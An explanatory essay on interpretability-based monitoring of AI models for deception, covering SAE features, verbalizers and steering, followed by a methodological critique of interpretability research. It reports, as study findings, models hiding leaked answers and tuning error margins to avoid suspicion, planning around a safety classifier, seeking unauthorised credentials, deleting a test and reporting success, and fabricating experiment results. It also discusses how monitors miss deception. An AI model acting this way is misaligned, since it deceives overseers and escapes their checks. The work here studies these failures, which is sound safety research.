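Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through one snapshot of the model. The researchers listed concepts that worried them, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being evaluated, and reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended). An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs, which are similar texts that differ in whether one of these concepts is present. The researchers used the pairs to find matching features, and added other features they had noticed while reading particular transcripts.

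For each feature in its examples, the card shows the texts that activate the feature most and the tokens it promotes. The card doesn't explain how the researchers worded the labels or report how well the labels predict when the features fire.

In some cases the researchers also used gradient attribution, which scores features much as gradient saliency scores pixels. Attribution can rank features differently than activation does. Suppose one feature has an activation of 10 and each unit of activation changes the output by 0.01, while another has an activation of 3 and each unit changes the output by 0.2. Input-times-gradient scores the first feature 0.1 and the second 0.6. The card gives no attribution scores for the features labelled "strategic manipulation", "guilt" or "concealment".

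To monitor training, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. It flagged a transcript if any of these activations was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set of comparison transcripts. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The pipeline discarded clusters in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

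A "strategic manipulation" feature flagged an episode in which the model searched for files about how its work would be scored. A "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" feature fired when the model had to delete some files but emptied them instead, because a bug had left it without a deletion tool. This was a valid solution, but the researchers worried that training on the episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions, since it seemed to represent emptying the files as morally wrong. In a separate investigation, a feature for concealed or deceptive actions fired as an early version of the model made a change that got around missing file permissions and then erased itself.

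"Guilt" is the easiest of these labels to read too much into. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic warns that its emotion probes detect emotion concepts that could apply to any character in the text, and says it doesn't treat their readings as evidence about the model's experience. The same caution should apply to a guilt feature.

The company did not use feature activations directly as a training signal. That was wise, because a model rewarded for keeping a "deception" feature inactive might learn to deceive without activating it.

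### A threshold that flags harmless transcripts

If a feature flags transcripts that score above the 99th percentile of the calibration set, it will flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 harmless transcripts of the same kind.

The number of flags also doesn't measure how common a problem is. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 transcripts involve real deception and the calibration set has the same mix. The threshold still flags about 1,000, so it misses at least 4,000 deceptive ones, however good the feature is.

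Monitoring more features produces more false alarms. With 20 unrelated features, the chance that a harmless transcript sets off at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The real figure would be lower, because features for related concepts tend to fire together.

The rule is also more likely to flag long transcripts, since it uses each transcript's highest activation. If a transcript of ordinary length has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, one ten times as long has about a 9.6% chance, assuming its parts behave independently. Long coding sessions could therefore look more deceptive than short ones even if nothing in them was wrong.

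Real cover-ups seem to have been very rare. A separate monitoring system at Anthropic found clear ones in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. A 99th-percentile threshold would flag 10,000 of every million transcripts, of which at most about one would contain a cover-up. The rate may be much higher in training, where the company used the features, but most flags would probably still be false alarms.

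The company used the flags to choose which transcripts to read, and they are still useful for that, but they aren't findings in themselves. The card also doesn't report how many transcripts the features flagged or how many the reviewers dismissed, so readers can't judge how often a "strategic manipulation" flag led to anything of interest.

### From an active feature to an intention to deceive

The table breaks the inference into claims that each need their own evidence. A reader can accept one without accepting the next.

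| Claim | Evidence in the card | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The feature was unusually active | Measured activations | "Unusual" depends on the calibration set |
| The label fits what activated it | Contrastive pairs, top examples, promoted tokens | Reading or fiction about a concept can also activate its feature |
| The model represented its own action this way | Timing within the transcript, agreement with a second method | The second method can invent details |
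| This representation influenced the action | Steering, for some features | Effects vary with strength and change during training |
| The model intended to deceive | The model's actions and written reasoning | Internal evidence sometimes suggests another explanation |

The second method is an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe the activations at one token in ordinary language. Anthropic acknowledges that the verbalizer may make up details, but if a concept appears repeatedly in its descriptions, Anthropic treats that as solid evidence that the activations represent the concept.

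The best-supported case of deception involved a leaked answer. Researchers had told the model not to read certain database records. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that answer without disclosing the leak and widened its reported margin of error to avoid looking suspicious.

No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly once the answer appeared. Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active as the model chose its margin of error. This comparison within one transcript is better evidence than a single high activation. However, the topic of the text had also changed by the time these later features were active, so they could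 partly reflect the topic.

But the strongest evidence of intent is the model's written reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". A person could understand this without looking at any features.

Similar features fired in a case that is harder to call deception. A safety classifier, a separate program that blocks risky actions, stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned a way around it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, although the text mentioned none of these. However, the verbalizer described the model as treating its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting around a check but did not show that the model thought this was wrong.

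The card's summary is less careful. It lists what seems to be the same episode among the cover-ups, and cites features for concealment and manipulation as evidence that these early versions were "aware their actions were deceptive". In another episode, the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. The detailed analysis found signs that the model represented the search as risky, but no clear evidence that it knew the search was wrong. Someone who read only the summary would miss both qualifications.

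### When the verbalizer and the features disagree

The verbalizer's descriptions often matched the features, which makes both more believable. But the two methods are not fully independent, since both use activations from the same model and may respond to the same surrounding text. Repetition across tokens rules out only occasional errors, because a verbalizer that gets a transcript wrong could make the same mistake at every token.

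In one training episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. It broke another test, deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer described thoughts about a grader at about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned one.

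That explanation is plausible, since what an SAE learns depends on the size of its dictionary. But if researchers count agreement as support and attribute disagreement to the SAE's limits, agreement is weaker support than it appears. The instructions also stated that most of the model's reward would come from making the tests pass, so a description of the activations might well mention grading. The researchers did not test whether the model's awareness of a grader affected its actions.

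Examples chosen because two methods agree can also be misleading. To find cases where the model privately suspected a test, Anthropic combined the verbalizer with a probe, although their results were only weakly correlated. It presented four examples that the verbalizer had flagged and the probe had scored in its top 5%. Suppose the verbalizer flags 7% of the model's turns. Even if the two methods were unrelated, about 35 of every 10,000 turns would meet both criteria by chance. The four examples therefore can't show that the methods are reliable.

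### What happened when researchers steered the features

Steering provides more direct evidence about a feature's influence. Anthropic took the episode with the login credentials and varied the strength of a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". Strong amplification suppressed the search for credentials, even though the label suggests it would encourage it. This was often because the model stopped and refused to continue. Subtracting the feature also suppressed the search, but the model then did the task by ordinary means.

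In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad behaviour more common and stronger amplification made it rarer. The researchers suggest that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it, so weak amplification may make the action more salient, while strong amplification may trigger a refusal. They point out that the ten emotion directions most similar to this feature were all negative, but the similarity was low (0.13 for the top three).

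If this interpretation is right, high activation of an "unsafe code" feature could mean that the model is about to misbehave or that it is about to refuse. A developer who suppressed the feature to make the model safer might also weaken its refusals.

In another experiment, the researchers cut off real transcripts just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had it continue from there many times. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or a cautious or perfectionist character had the opposite effect. In unsteered transcripts, too, positive emotion directions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones.

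These are good tests because the steering results and the ordinary transcripts agree. They also show that a pleasant label is a poor guide to safety. But the results concern the emotion and character directions, so they can't establish that the "concealment" feature caused a cover-up. The card describes no steering experiment on either of the two cover-ups it examines in detail.

Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. A steering result from a snapshot taken during training may therefore not apply to the released model.

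### What later system cards changed

Anthropic repeated the feature monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that when the model took reckless or destructive actions, interpretability showed that it "is aware that these actions are transgressive". The summary leaves out the distinction between representing an action as risky and believing it is wrong.

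Anthropic had changed its method by September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, relies on a natural language autoencoder to analyze the model's internals. Like the verbalizer, this tool describes activations in words. A Claude-based investigator used it to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model wrote. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. Anthropic had used the same pipeline for Claude Opus 5.

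The transcripts were also chosen differently. Behavioural monitoring had already flagged the ones the investigator read as concerning, which makes false alarms much less of a problem. Consider a detector that catches 80% of real cases and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless transcripts. If one transcript in a million contains a real case, fewer than one alarm in 10,000 is correct. If one in five does, about 95% of alarms are correct. The real improvement may be smaller, because harmless transcripts that already looked suspicious could cause more false alarms than ordinary ones.

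The disadvantage is that the investigator can no longer find problems in transcripts that behavioural monitoring classified as harmless. It is also instructed to look for mismatches, so finding some is not surprising. Anthropic had people review the flagged behaviours, which included suppressing a relevant caveat and knowingly breaking rules, and did not consider any of them a sign of significant misalignment.

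In one example, an early snapshot rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that one version had won "in my runs". It had no tool for running code, so the transcript alone proves that the claim was false. The internal descriptions add some evidence that the model knew this, since they portray it as inventing a story about an experiment.

Behavioural tests can be better for measuring how often a problem occurs. Anthropic gave the model coding tasks whose solutions were already somewhere in the files, and found that 70.1% of the time it used the leaked answer without telling the user. This closely resembles the leaked-answer episode in Mythos Preview, but here researchers could measure the behaviour without interpreting any features.

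*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, still has a section on the model's internals. The card also has an evaluation of goal-guarding, a model's attempt to keep training from changing its goals.

### False reassurance and false alarms

A false alarm may lead a developer to delay or retrain a harmless model. False reassurance is usually worse, because the developer may release a dangerous model after finding no active "deception" feature. In the episode with the deleted test, researchers who relied only on SAE features would have found no sign that the model was thinking about a grader.

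Stephen Casper's *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) argues that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they help engineers find and fix real problems, and that many papers treat an appealing interpretation of a few examples as a conclusion rather than a hypothesis. Part of this criticism applies to the episodes in the Mythos Preview card, since the researchers picked them from many more. But the researchers did much more than read feature labels, because their steering experiments tested whether changing the features changed the model's behavior.

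SAEs also did poorly in a practical comparison that Google DeepMind published in March 2025, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. The researchers wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. Probes built from SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes. Training the SAEs specifically on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team gave SAE research a lower priority but did not regard SAEs as useless.

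This result matters for monitoring Mythos Preview because Anthropic had listed most of the concepts it monitored in advance. As in the tests of neurons for detecting harmful text, an ordinary probe may do better than an SAE when researchers can collect labelled examples. The case for SAEs is stronger when researchers don't know what to look for, as when they read a suspicious transcript and notice an unexpected feature.

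Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, argues more broadly in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current methods miss part of what a network represents, so failing to find deception can't establish that there is none. He doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing will be highly reliable for superintelligent systems, and recommends interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several. In December 2025, the team set out an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. It chooses problems that matter for safety, tries simple methods first, and measures progress on tasks with a checkable result, rather than trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

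Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argued that a model capable of deception might also hide it from behavioural tests, so developers need an independent way to look inside the model. He compared the goal to a brain scan and hoped interpretability could reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published that year, gives this view some support. Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using SAEs among other methods. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so we can't credit their success to interpretability alone.

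The Mythos Preview card's work on evaluation awareness shows more clearly what internal evidence can add. After removing scenarios that mentioned testing, Anthropic found signs that the model suspected a test in 7.6% of its turns, mostly without writing this down. Unwritten suspicion appeared in about 29% of conversations, so anyone quoting a rate should specify the unit. As a control, Anthropic applied the verbalizer to about 2,700 turns from ordinary use inside the company. Only seven showed such signs, although the researchers caution that false alarms might be more common in high-stakes conversations.

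The researchers then inhibited directions related to evaluation awareness and repeated the behavioural tests. The model misbehaved somewhat more often, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. Random directions, made from pairs such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller effects or no clear effect. The ordinary tests therefore probably made the model look slightly safer than it was. Even with the steering, it misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

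This evidence is more convincing than the finding that a "concealment" feature was active, because the researchers changed the model's internal state, measured what it did and compared the result with a control. They also used directions built from contrastive pairs rather than SAE features. The result therefore supports Amodei's case for looking inside models and doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's doubts about SAEs.

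By November 2026, researchers still had not settled how much interpretability improves safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes pragmatic interpretability as one of six research orientations, alongside the older ambition of understanding networks completely. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures are not robust to sophisticated failures, such as a model pretending to be aligned, but they think it is unclear whether current interpretability methods can deal with those failures. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety, and they discuss how to combine interpretability with behavioural evaluation.

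## What critics want an interpretability claim to state

Researchers who report an explanation should say if it holds only for one dataset or one type of ablation. To make this routine, critics of interpretability research have proposed that researchers test results against a null model, list their assumptions, match their wording to their evidence, and state what an explanation is for.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

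In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using methods that were standard at the time, they found spots in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. A scan covers thousands of spots, and the analysis did not correct for testing so many at once. If each of 10,000 spots has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking active by accident, about ten will look active.

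*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, because researchers infer it from observing a network on a limited number of inputs. They should therefore report how uncertain the explanation is and compare it with a null model.

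One such comparison applies the same method to N randomised copies of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well) / (N + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper tried this with probes that detect whether a sentence from a film review is positive. Probes on every layer of BERT did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only those on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the copies. The other layers also contain grammatical information, but much of it is already in the numbers that represent each word, and it survives a pass through random layers. A comparison with guessing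 can't separate that information from whatever the trained layers add.

A developer who used a null model would not have trusted the Guided Backpropagation map of a hand X-ray, because the map looked the same after randomisation. A null model might not have helped with the truth probes that failed on negated statements, because a probe can beat every random network on ordinary statements and still fail on statements with "not" added.

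*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows this limit with SAE features from small Pythia language models. It labelled each feature with the next token most strongly associated with its activations. The labelling test rejected all 16 artificial features designed to be meaningless. The researchers then removed real features that had passed and checked whether the model got worse at predicting the labelled token in particular. This happened for 45% of the 405 features they could compare, and for 0.5% of control features with similar activity.

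The labels were therefore informative, but more than half of them failed the removal test. Some of those failures may be due to flaws in the test. In two of the four set-ups, it was unreliable even on directions that should have affected the token. In the other two, it detected 90% of such directions, but only 40% of the labelled features passed.

### When several explanations fit

A result can outperform every null model even when other explanations fit the evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. To test a circuit, a researcher sets the parts outside it to 0.

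| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, the circuits with A alone, B alone, and both parts all match the network perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't identify the right one, because A alone and B alone are the same size. Forcing each part to 1 in turn rules out every circuit except the one with both. Until someone runs that experiment, a researcher should report that either part is enough, rather than pick one. In a large network, however, researchers may not know which experiment would distinguish the candidates.

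Circuits that look different can compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Every circuit was for copying a sequence of tokens, but some were extracted using common tokens and others using rare ones. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with only one group of tokens generally helped with the other groups too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

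*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found a more serious conflict in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Mahale combined published settings for seven choices, such as the type of ablation and the measure of success, then used a fixed rule to turn the resulting circuits into statements of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and two statements picked at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common to late layers.

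Mahale also found that the circuits behaved differently when tested, so they were not just different depictions of one mechanism. Makou and colleagues had mainly varied the tokens, while Mahale varied the analysis, which may explain much of the difference between their results. An auditor who receives a single circuit can't tell which situation applies without asking for circuits found with other reasonable settings.

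### Listing the assumptions behind a causal claim

In statistics, evidence identifies an answer if the evidence and some stated assumptions together rule out every other answer. Suppose two numbers add up to 10. The total doesn't identify either number, but if we assume they are equal, both must be 5.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should list the assumptions behind any causal claim they make, as economists are expected to do. For activation patching, one assumption is that the patch does not activate a path the model doesn't normally use. For SAEs, one is that the dictionary recovers the model's own features rather than just one of many possible ways to divide up its activations.

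Lin and Liu object to "validation metric substitution", or reporting a good score instead of stating these assumptions. For example, a circuit's faithfulness score measures what happened when researchers switched off the rest of the model, but it doesn't show why that result singles out this circuit rather than another.

They audited ten well-known papers, which they chose deliberately rather than at random. One person coded each paper. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some. Five treated a score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, three did so in part, and two kept the score and the assumptions separate.

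In a larger audit of 30 papers, two coders read only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. They counted substitution in 19 papers under a strict rule and 26 under a looser one. They also recorded that none of the 30 had a section on assumptions, though an abstract usually wouldn't show whether a paper has one. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on how much each paper disclosed.

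The coding also seems harsh on Wang and colleagues, who found the Mary and John circuit. Lin and Liu list a circuit's completeness as a key assumption, yet they give that paper no credit for a falsifiability test, even though Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for missing parts and reported that it failed that test. The audits show that these papers rarely list their assumptions separately, but the audits are weak evidence about how often researchers ignore those assumptions.

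Such a list of assumptions might have prevented the patching illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. An author who had to write "this patch opens no unused path" would have had a reason to check this by patching the whole component. But authors can list only the assumptions they have thought of, and few people had considered this one before Makelov and colleagues published their example.

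### Matching the wording to the evidence

In *Position*, a separate paper with the same main title, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims using a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. The table applies the scheme to a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Evidence | Justified claim | Unjustified claim |
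|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusals on the prompts tested | This is the refusal mechanism |
| Counterfactual | For one harmful request that the model answered, an analysis finds a change that would have made it refuse | This change would have worked in this case | The same change would work on other requests |

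Counterfactual questions are hard in medicine because a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, but still has to decide what else to hold fixed. For example, ablating a name mover head gives one result if the backup heads can respond and another if the researcher freezes them.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how well the wording matched the evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the coding, with human oversight. By this coding, 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. A typical case was a patching experiment reported as having found "the circuit". The figure fell to 47.0% when the researchers excluded claims flagged only for a conventional phrase like this. When eight language models repeated the coding with fixed instructions, their figures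 ranged from 34% to 66%.

The count treats "may encode" the same as "encodes", so it is only a rough guide to how readers might misunderstand papers. Joshi and colleagues warn against using it as evidence that the papers' findings are wrong.

Applying Pearl's levels would have exposed the mistake of reading an SAE feature's label as a description of its effect. The label "AI self-disclaimer" came from text that activated the feature, which is evidence of association. A claim about what happens when someone amplifies the feature requires evidence from an intervention. The levels would not have helped the refused loan applicant, because a Shapley value is at the same level whether it is computed with the right reference group or the wrong one.

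### Stating what an explanation is for

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers keep inventing explanation methods without deciding what the methods should achieve. They had a language model answer questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. It classified 77% as proposing a new method, but only 11% as formally defining a goal for explanations and 11% as including a study with users. They checked 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 22.

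They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three-quarters had found the methods at least moderately helpful, but 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. More had chosen a method because it was easy to use (52.9%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%).

Moshkovitz and colleagues want each paper to define its goal precisely, make a claim that some experiment could refute, and test whether the explanation is faithful to the model. They also want the paper to describe a real use and, where possible, test the method with the people who would use it. They mainly criticize methods that are supposed to help users and, to a lesser extent, research that studies a network's internals for scientific understanding.

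These demands apply to the heat maps for chest X-rays. A trial can test the claim that heat maps help clinicians notice when a model is systematically wrong, whereas the claim that they make the model transparent is hard to refute. Jabbour and colleagues found little support for the first claim. Setting a goal in advance would also stop a company from choosing the most flattering measure afterwards, which would have been easy with LIME in the study of payment fraud.

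### Rewriting the claim about neuron 221

Suppose a researcher has searched only Quora questions and writes that "neuron 221 encodes song titles". The table adds the context missing from this claim, using the BERT study's later findings.

| Missing detail | What to write |
|---|---|
| Model and layer | BERT, position 221 of the final-layer sentence embedding |
| Data | Questions from Quora |
| Method | Annotators read the sentences with the highest activations and looked for a pattern |
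| Comparison | Top sentences for random directions, and sentences drawn at random |
| Range of validity | The strongest activations on Quora questions, but not those on Wikipedia text or novels |

The rewritten claim could be:

"The Quora questions that most strongly activate neuron 221 in BERT's final layer contain song titles. The sentences from Wikipedia and from novels that activate it most strongly show other patterns. Annotators found patterns about as often for random directions, so finding one here is not evidence that the neuron is special. We have not tested how the neuron affects BERT's output."

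The researcher searched only Quora, so they could not have known about the other patterns. But writing "tested only on Quora questions" would have been enough to warn readers not to rely on the label elsewhere.

The new version also drops the verb "encodes", which even the critics use inconsistently. Joshi and colleagues told their coders to put "encodes" at the highest level, but their checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. An author who kept the word could pass the checklist and still count as overclaiming in the survey.

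Another paper, *Position* (2026), argues for studying how models change during training. It also argues that interpretability claims should predict when a model will fail and which interventions would change its behaviour. The rewritten claim makes the modest prediction that, in a new sample of Quora questions, those that activate the neuron most will mention songs more often than questions picked at random. If they don't, the claim is wrong even for Quora.

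### Every null model involves a choice

One objection to requiring null models is that a poorly chosen one can make a result look better or worse than it is. *PhysSAE* (2026) encountered this problem with networks trained to solve equations from physics. A common null model shuffles a quantity's values across positions in space and time. Shuffling destroys smoothness, so every smooth quantity passed the test easily, whether or not training had anything to do with it. The paper instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as null models.

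Mahale's result reverses when circuit size is held fixed. With all sizes pooled, statements from the discovered circuits differed more often than statements from random circuits (73.2% against 67.7% of pairs). Among circuits of the same size, they differed less often (27.5% against 42.3%). The pooled comparison is misleading because a large random circuit touches every part of the model and so always produces the same statement. Someone who reported only that comparison could wrongly conclude that circuit discovery is worse than chance.

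The best response is to say what each null model can rule out, as *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) does. The paper used an SAE to detect the effects of further training on a model's activations, then repeated the analysis with a random dictionary and got nearly the same result. It concludes that "the detection does not require the trained dictionary", but not that any dictionary would work, because it tried only one random dictionary.

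### Disclosure does not make an assumption true

If the two numbers that add up to 10 are really 3 and 7, assuming they are equal gives the wrong answer, however clearly the author states the assumption. Authors could also paste the same list of assumptions into every paper. Lin and Liu recognise this risk, so they ask authors to test each core assumption, show how the conclusion would change if the assumption failed, or say what finding would count against it.

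Disclosure still helps because it lets other people check the assumptions behind a claim. If a lender names its reference group, an auditor can try another. But somebody has to do the check, and a company's customers usually can't. For decisions with serious consequences, an independent auditor should test the most important assumptions instead of accepting them as stated.

### Exploration and practical results

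Strict requirements could also discourage the exploratory work that produces new ideas. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), Christopher Potts defends the field's "creative, chaotic" style and enjoys wild experiments alongside careful theory, although he also wants firmer foundations. The critics mostly agree with him about exploration. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, and Joshi and colleagues say their checklist should not discourage exploration.

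Problems start when people repeat an exploratory idea as an established finding. Superposition, for example, became influential without evidence that later neurons used the car feature stored among the dog neurons. Authors could easily label such an idea "exploratory" so that readers know it hasn't been tested yet.

Proponents of pragmatic interpretability raise a more fundamental objection, that a method should be judged by whether it solves a useful task. On this view, a probe that reliably catches harmful requests is worth using even if nobody can identify what it detects. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test but fail in real use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a practical benchmark also needs a null model and an estimate of uncertainty.

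The pragmatic view is convincing when researchers can test a method on the task it will be used for. If a filter catches harmful requests in a large, recent sample of real traffic, and does better than a simple alternative, a company can reasonably use it without a theory of how it works, though the company should keep testing it as the traffic changes. Deception detectors are harder to judge this way, because developers have few confirmed cases to test them on and need them to work on kinds of deception the developers have never seen.
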